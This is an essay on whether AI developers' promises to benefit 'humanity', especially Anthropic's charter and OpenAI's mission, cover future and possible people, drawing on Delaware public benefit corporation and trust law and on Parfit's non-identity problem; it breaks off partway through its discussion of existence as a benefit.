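# Whether future generations count in AI developers' "long-term benefit of humanity" language

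## The mission statements and the people they might mean

Several companies that build the most capable AI systems promise in their founding documents to benefit humanity. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, commits in its corporate charter "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". The mission of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". OpenAI defines AGI as largely autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work better than people can. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, the legal scholar Maroussia Lévesque (2026) compares these two missions with Google DeepMind's, which is to build AI responsibly "to benefit humanity", and finds the aspirations remarkably similar.

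Humanity includes everyone alive today on any account, but none of the three phrases settles whether it also includes future people. It is less clear that the word covers people who will be alive in 2200, and less clear still that it covers people who will be born only if someone makes a particular choice now.

### How the wording changed

In its 2021 certificate of incorporation (the charter that creates a corporation and fixes its purpose), Anthropic undertook to develop AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Every later version up to 2024 instead uses the company's present phrase, "the long term benefit of humanity". Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about the governance of AI companies, obtained the certificates from the State of Delaware, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) compared them.

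Willison gives no date for the switch, but it came no later than October 2023, when the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance published *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), which reproduces the new wording. The idea dates from at least 2021, when Anthropic put a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into its investment documents. The amendment may therefore only have brought the purpose clause into line with the name of the body meant to protect it. That is a guess, though it fits the dates. The phrase still appears in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26. *Anthropic makes stock market debut* (Revell, 2026) reports that the shares began trading on November 19.

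That committee became the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. They elect, and can remove, the directors who are due to form a majority of Anthropic's board. Anthropic gave the Trust the same purpose as the company, so any ambiguity in "the long-term benefit of humanity" affects the trustees too.

OpenAI has changed its wording more often. When it launched in December 2015, its stated goal on its website was to advance digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", as quoted in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015). OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and American nonprofits must describe their mission each year on a tax return. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, compared the returns for 2016 through 2024. The first has "humanity as a whole".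 The returns for 2020 through 2023 have only "humanity", and in 2022 OpenAI added that its AI should benefit humanity "safely". In the return for 2024, it cut the statement to one sentence about AGI that "benefits all of humanity". That return became public in November 2025, according to Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, who was mainly concerned with the removal of "safely".

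Willison describes the last change as expanding "humanity" to "all of humanity". That was an expansion on the tax form, but probably not in the company's thinking. OpenAI had already used "all of humanity" in its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles. An open letter by opponents of its later restructuring, *OpenAI’s Proposed Corporate Restructuring* (2025), quotes the same words from the nonprofit's articles of incorporation and dates the amended articles to April 23, 2020. So "all of humanity" was going into a weightier document in the same year that "as a whole" was dropped from the tax return. Delaware News (2025), the state government's news service, dates the phrase to the nonprofit's incorporation in 2015, which does not match the wording on OpenAI's website at the time. OpenAI's explanation, which Gioino quotes, is that it "rephrased" the mission to serve the same goal. It kept "all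 of humanity" in the policy agenda that OpenAI (2026) published in June.

These revisions show no decision to include later generations or to exclude them, but the surrounding text gives some hints about what "all" meant. In 2015 OpenAI wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". In the Charter it promised, under the heading "Broadly distributed benefits", to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power". In this context, "all" looks like a guard against the benefits going to a small group among people alive at the same time. The Charter does have a heading that includes "long-term", but the term there describes safety, and the paragraphs under it cover safety research and the danger of a race in the last stages of building AGI. None of this excludes people born later, but it does suggest that OpenAI was thinking about something else when it chose the word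 "all".

Anthropic's discarded phrase in one way suggests future generations more strongly than its replacement does. Culture and technology pass from one generation to the next, and "improvement" implies something that lasts. "Long-term benefit" added an explicit reference to time but dropped the idea of a civilization getting better.

Within days of OpenAI's launch, the philosopher Patrick Lin asked who gets to define the good outcome for humanity, in remarks that the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2015) reposted. At Anthropic, it seems to be mostly the company itself. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), experts judge that the company has wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it benefits society. Presumably it has similar leeway in deciding whose benefit to measure. Lévesque would add that all three companies resolve conflicts in favor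 of financial interest anyway. If so, the scope of "humanity" matters less for predicting what they will do than for judging whether they have kept their promises.

### Present, future and possible people

To separate the groups involved, suppose a town council learns that the dam above its valley will fail in 150 years unless engineers reinforce the foundations now, while they can still reach them.

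Present people are everyone alive at the time of the decision. They will pay for the work, and if they live normal lifespans, none of them will be alive when the dam fails.

Future people are those who will live later, whoever they turn out to be. Nobody can name the families who will live in the valley in 150 years, but if the town is still there, somebody will be in the water's path and will drown.

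In a second case, the lower valley is empty and perfectly safe, and the council has to choose whether to open it for housing. If it does, newcomers will arrive, meet one another and have children who would otherwise never have existed. These children are possible people, meaning people who will exist only if we make certain choices. They don't need the council's protection, so the question is whether the good lives they would lead are in themselves a reason to build the houses. Many people who find it obvious that the council should fix the dam will find it strange to count those lives as a reason to build.

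The groups overlap. Once the houses are up, the children who will be born there are future people. Even the work on the dam will change who gets born, since it brings in workers and changes who meets whom, and philosophers have long worried about what follows from that. The two cases differ in the reason given, which for the dam is that someone will be there and things will go badly for them, and for the houses is that someone could be there and things would go well.

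### Four readings of "humanity"

With these groups in hand, a developer's promise to benefit humanity can mean at least four things.

1. Humanity is present people only. A developer keeps its promise by benefiting everyone alive when it makes its decisions. The failing dam matters only so far as people now alive care about the valley or about their descendants.
2. Humanity is present people and whoever lives later. The people who would drown in 150 years count as members, just as the council does. But the promise gives no reason to make sure that there are any later people.
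3. Humanity is all of these and possible people too, whose good lives count as a reason to let them exist. A developer that prevents those lives from happening has given up something the promise covers, even though nobody is left to complain.
4. Humanity is a continuing whole that can itself fare well or badly, much as people talk about the fortunes of a nation or a language. It could decline by losing its knowledge or its arts, and its end would be bad for it, over and above what happened to any of its members.

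Ordinary usage helps a little in choosing among these readings. A donor who endows a library "for the long-term benefit of the town" would be puzzled to hear that children born next year fall outside the gift, which counts against reading 1. The example doesn't support reading 3, because nobody takes the endowment as a reason for the townspeople to have bigger families. Reading 4 is harder to rule out, because donors do say they want the town itself to thrive, and it isn't obvious whether they mean anything beyond the good of its successive residents. So reading 2 is probably the one most people would think of first. Still, a corporate charter is a legal text that lawyers draft for directors, so ordinary usage is only a starting point for interpreting it.

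### What "long-term" leaves open

The word "long-term", which appears in Anthropic's phrase but not in OpenAI's, doesn't settle whether future generations count, because it can describe how long a benefit lasts, or when it arrives, without describing who receives it. A vaccine that protects a child for seventy years is a long-term benefit to a present person. Reinforcing a dam that would otherwise fail after everyone now alive has died is also a long-term benefit, but only to future people. Concern for future people also doesn't require a distant horizon, since a child conceived next year is one of them.

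In business, "long-term" often means little more than looking past the next quarter's earnings. Some of Anthropic's usage is close to this. When Anthropic announced the Trust, it explained that the company's legal form lets the board weigh "long- and short-term externalities", meaning costs and benefits that fall on outsiders who never agreed to a transaction. There the word describes when an effect arrives. Anthropic also expected the trustees to focus mainly on "long-range issues", such as careful testing of future models for catastrophic risks and security strong enough to withstand a nation-state. These issues concern the next few generations of models much more than the next few generations of people. They are long-range compared with day-to-day commercial decisions, which Anthropic expected the Trust to leave alone.

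The same announcement contains some support for a wider reading. Anthropic justifies its unusual governance by arguing that customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company for terms that suit them, while others it affects cannot. It gives the general public as an example. People who do not exist yet are a clearer example, since they can't bargain with anyone, and they would also be affected by the "fundamental threats to humanity" that Anthropic lists among the stakes. The argument extends naturally to later generations, but the announcement doesn't mention them.

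Even if Anthropic's charter had promised benefits over the next thousand years, that would not by itself include the unborn. Advanced AI might lead to medicine that slows or stops aging, and many people alive now might then live for centuries. A dam due to fail in 150 years would then threaten the council members themselves, and a company could plan for the year 3000 while caring about nobody born after today. Some formal models of when to launch advanced AI rely on this possibility, counting only present people and allowing for them to live very long lives.

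### Extinction and two views of value

The four readings differ most over existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Such a loss can occur even if people survive, for example through lock-in, a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, that later people cannot undo. *Better Futures*, an essay series from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, draws a similar distinction between two ways of improving the future. One is to make sure that humanity survives near-term catastrophes, among which the series includes permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. The other is to raise the quality of the future if humanity does survive.

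A permanent tyranny that begins a century from now would be a disaster on readings 2, 3 and 4, but it would hardly count on reading 1 unless present people live to see it or mind about it now. Extinction divides the readings differently. In the simplest case, everyone alive lives out a full life but no more children are ever born. Present people's work and plans would lose much of their point, and that loss counts on every reading. Reading 2 adds nothing further, because there are no later people for whom things go badly. Reading 3 adds the loss of every good life that would have followed, and reading 4 adds the end of humanity as a whole. A catastrophe caused by AI would kill billions of present people, so it would matter on every reading, and the readings differ only over how much else would be lost.

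Two views about what makes one outcome better than another lie behind this. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone. On an impersonal view, good lives add value to the world even if nobody would have been worse off without them. Reading 1 fits a strict person-affecting view that counts only present people. Reading 2 fits a broader version, though that version has difficulty with choices that also change who is born. Reading 3 fits most easily with the impersonal view. Reading 4 fits neither very well, unless one treats humanity itself as a kind of someone.

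People's views about who matters morally don't settle how they interpret a charter. A director might be convinced that possible people matter enormously and still think the company promised them nothing, while another who privately holds a strict person-affecting view might accept that the charter covers grandchildren.

How fast to build advanced AI depends on whether future generations count. Each year of delay deprives people alive today of cures and comforts that some of them will not live to see, but a year of further safety work may lower the chance of extinction. The more weight we give to people who could live later, the longer a delay we can justify for the same reduction in that chance.

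## What the developers' documents and the law require

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit, the interests of those the company affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. The duties that Anthropic's promise to humanity places on its directors therefore depend on Delaware law as well as on the promise's wording. Delaware courts generally read a charter much as they read a contract. They start from the ordinary meaning of the words and turn to other evidence if the words are ambiguous. It is unclear whether "humanity" includes people not yet born, so a court could consider the companies' other statements.

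### What the companies have written elsewhere

When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it described outsiders who cannot bargain with a company as "non-contracting parties such as the general public". That wording could include people not yet born, but Anthropic's examples of harm to outsiders are more immediate. They include factory pollution, the risks that banks create for the financial system, and economic disruption from AI. Anthropic said it needed the Trust because of "the potential for extreme events", and an extreme event caused by AI would probably hurt present people first.

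The cover of the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 repeats the promise to humanity without explaining whom it includes. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before its shares began trading, has the same wording on its cover. Another sentence from the company's filings, which ABC News quotes, hints a little more at future generations. Anthropic wants to "help bring humanity safely into an era" in which AI has tremendous influence over human affairs. This wording describes humanity as passing from one era into another, as a nation might. But if Anthropic expects that era within a few years, those who enter it will mostly be people alive now.

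Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the prospectus also warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Most investors will take "existential" to mean that everyone dies. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article carried by KSL, summarized Anthropic's warnings as saying that its AI could "kill up to 8 billion people", roughly the number alive today. The figure would be far higher if it included the later generations that extinction would prevent, but it may only be the reporters' shorthand.

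A prospectus is not a good place to look for a company's considered view about who counts, because the company writes it to sell shares and protect itself from lawsuits. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly, and thinks Anthropic wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible.

One part of the filing does address the distant future. According to KSL, Anthropic expects to outlive its founders and has planned in case the Trust's special stock passes to someone the mission doesn't bind. Directors would still have to follow the "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose". If Anthropic means its promise to bind directors decades from now, those directors will serve people who weren't born when the company made it. That seems to favor reading 2, on which humanity includes future generations.

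A defender of reading 1 could reply that "humanity" means whoever is alive at the time of each decision, so each board would serve only the people of its own time. This is consistent but odd, because Anthropic would have promised that its board in 2080 will care for people whom its present board may ignore, even if the present board's decisions do more to shape those people's lives.

OpenAI's Charter contains a stronger phrase: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary, such as a trustee, looks after someone else's affairs and must put that person's interests first. Such duties can be owed to the unborn, since a family trust can provide for grandchildren who don't exist yet, so the phrase could cover later generations. But the next sentence is about money. In it, OpenAI says it expects to need "substantial resources" and promises to minimize conflicts of interest among its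 "employees and stakeholders". As with the word "all", the worry seems to have been about a few people gaining at everyone else's expense. OpenAI also undertook to act in humanity's best interests "throughout its development", meaning the development of AGI, which limits how long OpenAI's efforts must last but not who may benefit from them.

OpenAI's chief executive published a newer set of principles in April 2026. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) mostly treats people as users of AI, and describes the company's goal as putting general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible", which can only apply to people who exist. Another sentence is more open to interpretation: "We want a future where everyone can have an excellent life." "Everyone" most naturally means everyone living in that future, including some people who haven't been born yet. The principles don't suggest that OpenAI should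 try to increase the number of such people. Altman can also imagine periods when OpenAI would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". This would mean choosing between benefits now and safety later, but Altman doesn't explain whose safety would justify it.

The Trust announcement, the Charter and *Our principles* don't mention later generations, so a board could adopt either reading 1 or reading 2 without contradicting any of the three documents. The omission shouldn't count for much against including later generations, because the Trust announcement doesn't mention children either, and nobody concludes that Anthropic left children out.

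### What Delaware law counts as a public benefit

Section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* defines a public benefit as a "positive effect (or reduction of negative effects)" on one or more "categories of persons, entities, communities or interests". Effects on stockholders as stockholders do not count. Almost any other kind of effect qualifies, and the examples include artistic and technological effects.

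Much of this definition can apply to future people. A category can include people who don't exist yet. If a company's stated benefit is to help people with malaria, someone who catches malaria in 2060 belongs to the category, and the company would not need to amend its charter to include them. The words "reduction of negative effects" also help, since they suggest that making a disaster less likely can itself be a benefit. "Communities" leaves room for reading 4, on which humanity is a continuing whole.

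Reading 3, which counts the good lives of possible people as a reason to let them exist, fits the statute less easily. The statute requires an effect on someone or something, and philosophers disagree about whether bringing a person into existence has an effect on that person in the relevant sense. The word "interests" might avoid this problem, but one word is weak support for the reading.

A Delaware company could therefore name future generations in its charter. Anthropic did not, but this is only weak evidence against the wider readings, because a lawyer who thought "humanity" obviously included future generations would have seen no need to add them.

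Anthropic's original purpose was the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". "Cultural" and "technological" both appear in the list of examples in the statute's definition, so Anthropic's lawyers may have borrowed them from there. If so, the old wording is weaker evidence of concern for an inherited civilization than it seems.

Section 362 also requires these companies to operate in a "responsible and sustainable manner". In environmental policy, "sustainable" usually implies leaving enough for future generations. But Delaware's lawmakers did not define the word, and in a business statute it could mean only staying solvent without doing damage.

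Finally, the charter must identify one or more "specific" public benefits, and "humanity" is not a specific group. Anthropic could reply that its specific benefit is an activity, the responsible development of advanced AI, and that humanity's long-term benefit is the reason for it. Even then, directors would still have to decide who belongs to humanity, because how much testing a responsible developer does before a launch depends on whose safety is at stake.

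### A duty that outsiders cannot claim

In 2023 Anthropic wrote that Delaware law "expressly permits" its directors to balance profit against other interests, but in the 2026 prospectus it told investors that it is "required to balance" them. Both descriptions are fair. Under section 365(a), the board "shall" run the company in a way that balances the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit in the charter. The rest of section 365 makes this requirement so hard to violate that it works mostly as a permission.

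Under section 365(b) of the Delaware Code, directors owe no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit or the effect of the company's conduct on that person. If a patient died of a disease that a delayed model would have helped to cure, the patient's family could not use the public benefit provisions to sue the directors for breach of duty. Neither could a worker whose job the model eliminated.

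The directors have duties to the company and its stockholders. But when a decision involves the three-way balance, they satisfy those duties if the decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The last condition is met if even one sensible person could approve, so directors don't have to show that most would.

Directors who fail this test may still face little personal liability. Delaware lets companies shield directors from damages and cover their legal costs, except when directors act disloyally or in bad faith. Under Section 365(c), failing to meet the balancing requirement counts as neither disloyalty nor bad faith, unless the director had a conflict of interest or the company's charter sets a stricter rule. A company could adopt such a rule to give its promise to humanity more force.

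The public benefit corporation form does free directors from always having to take the highest price. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrated this for ABC News with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. According to Gadinis, even if Twitter's directors thought Musk was the wrong person to control a public forum, his offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duties. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that concern. If an investor offers Anthropic a fortune to release a dangerous model, its directors have similar room to refuse.

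These rules also limit what OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity can mean in law. OpenAI was a nonprofit when it wrote those words, and it now runs its business through a public benefit corporation. The directors of such a corporation do not owe humanity a fiduciary duty just because its charter names humanity as the beneficiary. The law lets directors consider both people alive today and people born in 2150, but it gives neither group a legal claim.

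### Whether the unborn can be "materially affected"

Directors could consider future people as part of the public benefit if "humanity" includes them. They could also count future people among "those materially affected by the corporation's conduct", a phrase the statute doesn't define. This second route doesn't depend on what Anthropic meant by "humanity".

Suppose a chemical company buries drums of waste that will leak in 80 years. A child born 75 years from now drinks the contaminated water and falls ill. The company's conduct surely affected the child, and the illness is material.

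Nothing in the phrase requires that the people affected already exist when the decision is made. The phrase could be read to cover only people affected at that time, which would exclude the child, who isn't anybody yet. But that reading would also exclude adults who already live nearby, because the waste hasn't affected anyone when the board decides to bury the drums. The law can only require directors to consider future effects.

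A better objection is that section 365(b) refers to the interests of a "person", which in law usually means a human being who has been born or an organization such as a company. Lawmakers may have had the same group in mind when they wrote about "those" materially affected. However, section 365(b) limits who can claim a duty from directors, and lawmakers may well have wanted directors to consider more people than could sue them.

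The word "materially" is also hard to apply because effects on people in 2150 are very uncertain. Companies face a similar problem under American securities law when they have to decide whether a possible future event is "material" to investors. Courts in those cases weigh how likely the event is against how large it would be. If a Delaware court reasoned the same way, a 1% chance that a model helps establish a permanent tyranny could be material to the people who would live under it, but a faint chance of a small inconvenience would not be.

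The phrase fits extinction less well, because if everyone dies in 2050, nobody is alive in 2150 for the company's conduct to have affected. A director who relied on the phrase alone would have to treat a lasting tyranny as a harm to later generations, but extinction as a harm only to the people alive when it happens. To also give weight to the people who would never be born, the director would need the public benefit clause, and would have to read "humanity" there in the sense of reading 3 or 4.

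Like the work on the dam, decisions about AI change who is born, so it is less clear that those decisions make later people worse off. Lawyers rarely worry about this, and a judge would probably find it easier to count the poisoned child than to justify leaving the child out.

On balance, the phrase can include future people, though a court could reasonably decide otherwise. The answer would affect only what directors may consider. Even a court that included future people would not let someone born in 2150, or anyone acting for them, enforce the duty under this part of Delaware law.

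### Which stockholders can sue

Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. Under section 367, the plaintiffs in a private company must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a company listed on a national stock exchange, they must own at least 2% or shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less.

Going public greatly reduced the shareholding that plaintiffs need to sue at Anthropic. Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 each on November 18, so a group of plaintiffs needs about 24,100 shares at that price, worth $2 million. Had the company stayed private, they would have needed 2% of it, or $30 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation reported in Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). A hundred people with $20,000 each can now meet the requirement.

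This gives people who care about later generations one way to challenge the board. A charity concerned with the far future could buy $2 million of Anthropic's stock and sue as a stockholder if the board seemed to ignore people not yet born. Delaware generally requires a stockholder who sues on a company's behalf to have owned shares at the time of the disputed decision, so the charity would have to buy them in advance. The court would also judge the board by the very lenient test in section 365(b). An investor who thought the board cared too much about the far future could sue in the same way.

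The Trust itself probably could not sue. Its stock has no economic rights, and the blogger loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, counted only one share of it before the offering. One share is far less than 2% of the company, and it seems unlikely to have a market value of $2 million without economic rights. If the trustees thought the directors were neglecting humanity, their remedy would be to replace the directors they elect.

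Under section 366, the company must report to all its stockholders, however few shares they hold, at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of those it affects. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring progress, and supplies "objective factual information" about the company's success in meeting those objectives. The company needn't publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it to.

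A board could use the report to state whether it counts later generations. But the requirement for facts discourages this, because a company can count the patients it helped last year but can't measure how people born after 2100 are doing. It could report on things that should matter to them, such as safety test results, but stockholders still wouldn't know whether the board had those people in mind.

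### A trust without beneficiaries

In an ordinary private trust, the trustees hold property for beneficiaries, who can go to court if the trustees misuse it. The beneficiaries have to be identifiable, so a private trust for "humanity" would probably be invalid even if everyone agreed on what the word meant. Anthropic avoided this problem by setting up a purpose trust, which serves a purpose and gives no beneficiary a claim.

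Under the current text of section 3556 of title 12 of Delaware's code, which the legal website Counsel Stack reproduces, a trust is valid if its declared purpose is "not impossible of attainment", even if the purpose isn't charitable and no identifiable person is a beneficiary. The trustees may apply the trust's property only to its intended use. For Anthropic's Trust, the important property is its special stock, so the trustees would be breaking the terms if they used their votes to favor investors in a way the purpose didn't support.

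Because there are no beneficiaries to complain, someone else has to hold the trustees to the trust's purpose. Delaware calls this person an enforcer. The trust's founding document can appoint one, and if it doesn't, the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, can. Anthropic's outside lawyers wrote in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that the Trust's agreement gives this role to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough of its stock for long enough. They did not state how much or how long, and according to loops, the agreement was not public as of October 7, 2026.

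Anthropic and its stockholders can sue the trustees who are supposed to oversee the company, which is a strange way to protect the long-term benefit of humanity. The arrangement makes more sense given the Trust's full purpose, which is to make sure that Anthropic balances its stockholders' interests with its mission and the interests of those it affects. Stockholders have a stake in that balance, but they have much less reason to sue the trustees for giving too little weight to people born after 2100, although nothing in the lawyers' account rules out such a suit.

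Unless the trust's document provides otherwise, a person with an interest in the trust's purpose can ask the Court of Chancery to appoint or remove an enforcer. But the statute excludes anyone whose interest is only "a general public interest". When the purpose is to benefit everyone, almost everybody's interest in it is general, so a group that campaigns for future generations would struggle to show that it had a more specific interest.

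Delaware tightened these rules after Anthropic created the Trust. Delaware Code's *Trust for other noncharitable purposes* (2020) already allowed trusts without identifiable beneficiaries and let the founding document name who could enforce them. Delaware General Assembly's *HB 103* (2025), which the governor signed that August, added that the document may give one person "exclusive standing" to enforce the trust. It also made enforcers fiduciaries by default, so they must use their power loyally and not just for their own advantage. If that default applies to Anthropic and its investors, they could not properly sue the trustees merely to raise the share price.

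Delaware Code's *Administration of charitable trusts or noncharitable purpose trusts; cy pres rule* (2023) forbids changing or eliminating a trust's purpose except through specified procedures, one of which is modification by consent. For a trust with no identifiable beneficiary, the current section 3556 requires every enforcer then serving to consent, or at least to state in writing that they do not object, unless the trust's document provides otherwise. If someone proposed to narrow the Trust's purpose to people alive today, the default rules would therefore require the enforcers' approval, but nobody would have to consult a representative of the people left out.

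In one way, this arrangement helps future people. If the Trust had needed beneficiaries, its lawyers would have had to define them and might have chosen people or organizations that already existed. A purpose can include the interests of people in 2200 without anyone having to identify them. But neither future people nor living members of the public can enforce it.

### Charitable trusts and OpenAI's foundation

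A charitable trust also lacks a fixed set of beneficiaries, but the law gives it a different protector. If someone leaves money to relieve poverty in a town, nobody can list the people it will help, and many of them may not be born for a century. American law therefore generally relies on the state's attorney general to enforce the trust on behalf of the public, which can include the town's future poor as well as its present poor.

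Anthropic's Trust probably could not have been a charitable trust, because a charitable trust must have exclusively charitable purposes and Anthropic's trustees also have to care about the company's profits.

OpenAI's structure is closer to that of a charity. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the public benefit corporation that runs the business. The Foundation is a corporation, not a trust, but attorneys general also oversee charitable corporations. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, Delaware's attorney general negotiated conditions before agreeing not to object. One condition requires the directors of the business to consider only the mission, not stockholders' profits, on questions of safety and security.

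That condition makes the meaning of "all of humanity" more important at OpenAI than the meaning of the corresponding phrase is at Anthropic. Anthropic's directors may always weigh humanity's benefit against profit, so counting future people only strengthens the case for humanity's benefit. When OpenAI's directors decide whether a model is safe enough, they are supposed to consider only the mission, so their decision could depend on whether the mission includes people born after 2100.

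An attorney general is still an imperfect representative of future generations. Delaware's is elected by current voters, who mostly want benefits now. The office also has to choose its cases, and a claim that OpenAI has shortchanged people in the twenty-second century would compete with cases about fraud and water pollution. But an attorney general can sue for the public without owning stock, and the eight sections on public benefit corporations give no official a comparable role.

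### A delay for the sake of people born after 2100

Suppose Anthropic has finished a powerful new model. Its safety staff tell the board that another year of testing would cut the chance of a permanent lock-in from 3% to 2%. They expect the lock-in to develop slowly, so nearly all the harm would fall on people born after 2100. Patients alive today would wait a year longer for medicines the model might help discover. The delay would also be expensive, because customers might move to a competitor with a better model, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The board votes for the delay, and the minutes give people born after 2100 as the reason.

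The law very probably permits this. The directors heard from their staff about the costs and risks, so their decision was informed. It was disinterested unless one of them stood to gain from it, for example by owning a large part of a competitor. Owning Anthropic stock would not by itself be a conflict under section 365(c). Plenty of people with sound judgment would accept a year's delay to make a permanent tyranny less likely.

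A stockholder's best argument would be that the board should not have weighed the interests of people born after 2100 at all. The stockholder would say that "humanity" means present people, that "those materially affected" means people who already exist, and that the board has therefore spent the company's money on people neither phrase covers. The meaning of the phrases would then matter in court, but the stockholder would probably still lose, because a sensible director could read either one more broadly. The board could also protect itself by recording other reasons for its decision, such as the small chance that the lock-in comes early enough to harm people alive today.

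The board has to balance later generations' interests with the stockholders', so it could not stop all sales and spend all of Anthropic's money on protecting people in the year 3000. That would ignore the stockholders altogether, whereas a year's delay would be far less extreme.

The law would also permit the board to hear the same evidence and launch immediately. Directors could reasonably think that a one-point reduction in a speculative risk isn't worth a year of lost cures, or that a less careful competitor would simply launch first. Their decision would be harder to defend if they had refused to hear the evidence, because it might then not have been informed. The balancing duty may do no more for people born after 2100 than give directors a reason to find out how a launch might affect them. Even then, directors need to inform themselves about those effects only if people born after 2100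 count in the balance.

Very few people could challenge either decision. Stockholders with $2 million in shares could sue, but probably could not collect damages from the directors. Smaller investors could sell their shares but would have trouble voting the board out, because the Trust elects most of the directors and a company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the votes for the others. The trustees could remove directors they had elected, and Anthropic or a qualifying group of stockholders could sue the trustees if they abused that power. The balancing duty would give no claim to a patient who missed a cure because of the delay, or to a person born in 2101 into a tyranny that the extra testing might have prevented.

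Anthropic seems unlikely to use this freedom by itself. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the company won't slow frontier AI development on its own and wants any slowdown to apply across the industry. Anthropic also told investors that it will lose to its competitors unless it succeeds at using AI to improve AI. Delaware law would permit but not require its directors to accept some of that loss for the sake of later generations.

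## Whether people not yet born can be benefited

To benefit someone normally means to make that person better off than they would otherwise have been. A vaccine benefits a child by making the child less likely to fall ill. This definition raises a problem, which Delaware law does not address, for a board that delays launching a powerful AI by a year for the sake of people born after 2100. The delay also changes which people are born after 2100, so the board may be unable to identify anyone alive in 2200 whom it would make better off.

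The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). It causes the most difficulty for reading 2, on which later people belong to humanity just as present people do. If nothing a developer does now can make later people better or worse off, it hardly matters whether the promise includes them.

### How a launch date changes who is born

The chapter *The Non-Identity Problem* (Parfit, 1984) starts from the fact that each person grows from one particular egg and sperm. If a couple had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. A policy that affects daily life for long enough changes whom people marry and when they conceive, so the share of people who owe their existence to the policy keeps growing, "like ripples in a pool". Parfit thinks that after one or two centuries this would be true of everyone in the community, and he asks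 how many of us could truly claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars.

A powerful AI would probably change daily life at least as much as the railways did. Suppose a developer can launch in 2027 or test for another year and launch in 2028. With the earlier launch, some people lose their jobs sooner and move to another city, and a patient who would have died recovers and has a daughter. A child conceived on the other side of the world a week after the 2027 launch would probably exist either way. But by 2200, everyone alive may be someone who would not have been born if the developer had chosen the other date.

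Parfit's main example is a community that must choose between depleting and conserving its resources. If it depletes them, the quality of life is slightly higher for two centuries than it would have been under conservation, then much lower for many centuries. The people born in those later centuries still have lives worth living, and they would never have existed if the community had conserved, so depletion is not worse for any of them. Parfit finds it very implausible that there is no objection to depletion, but the objection cannot be that it makes those people worse off.

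The same reasoning applies if the early launch brings cures a year sooner but also leads to a lasting tyranny. If a woman living under it in 2200 could complain to the directors, they could answer that she would never have been born if they had waited, and that her life, though unfree, is worth living. A delay would also not have made anyone in 2200 better off in the ordinary sense, because the free people living then would otherwise never have existed.

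This defense fails if the tyranny is so cruel that her life is not worth living. It also fails when a decision does not affect who is born. Parfit imagines someone who leaves broken glass in a wood, where it cuts a child a hundred years later. If burying the glass would not have changed who was born, the person who left it has harmed the child in the ordinary sense. Some of a developer's decisions may be like this, but the launch date of a powerful model affects who is born.

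A few philosophers accept the directors' defense. David Boonin agrees that choices like depletion can make things go much worse, but denies that they are wrong when they are worse for nobody. He compares them with failing to give a small sum that would save a distant child's life, which most people consider a pity but not wrong. Parfit (2017) replies in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* that this excuse depends on how much sacrifice doing better would require. If someone could have avoided the much worse outcome without any sacrifice by anyone, it is hard to see how they acted rightly.

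Some patients would die waiting if a developer delayed an AI launch, so Boonin's comparison is stronger here than in Parfit's simpler cases. But the comparison would not excuse a developer that has promised good results. Boonin accepts that the outcome is worse, and the directors promised to pursue humanity's long-term benefit, which takes more than avoiding wrongdoing.

### Existence as a benefit

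The directors might add that they did the woman a favor, since she would not have existed without the early launch. *Reasons and Persons* discusses in an appendix whether causing someone to exist can benefit them. The natural objection is that a benefit must leave someone better off than they would otherwise have been, and never existing is not a way of being badly off.

Parfit answers by comparing starting a life with saving one. Being dead, like never existing, is arguably not a way of being badly off, yet everyone agrees that a rescuer benefits a drowning child. If saving a life just after it starts can benefit someone even though the alternative wouldn't be worse for them, it seems arbitrary to require a worse alternative when the act is starting that life. Being caused to exist can then be good for a person without being *better* for that person than the alternative. Parfit claims only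 that this position is defensible. Bykvist, in *The Benefits of Coming into Existence*, agrees that we can create things that are good or bad for the people we create, but holds that nothing has any value, even neutral value, for someone who doesn't exist, so no created person is better off than they would have been if they had not been created.

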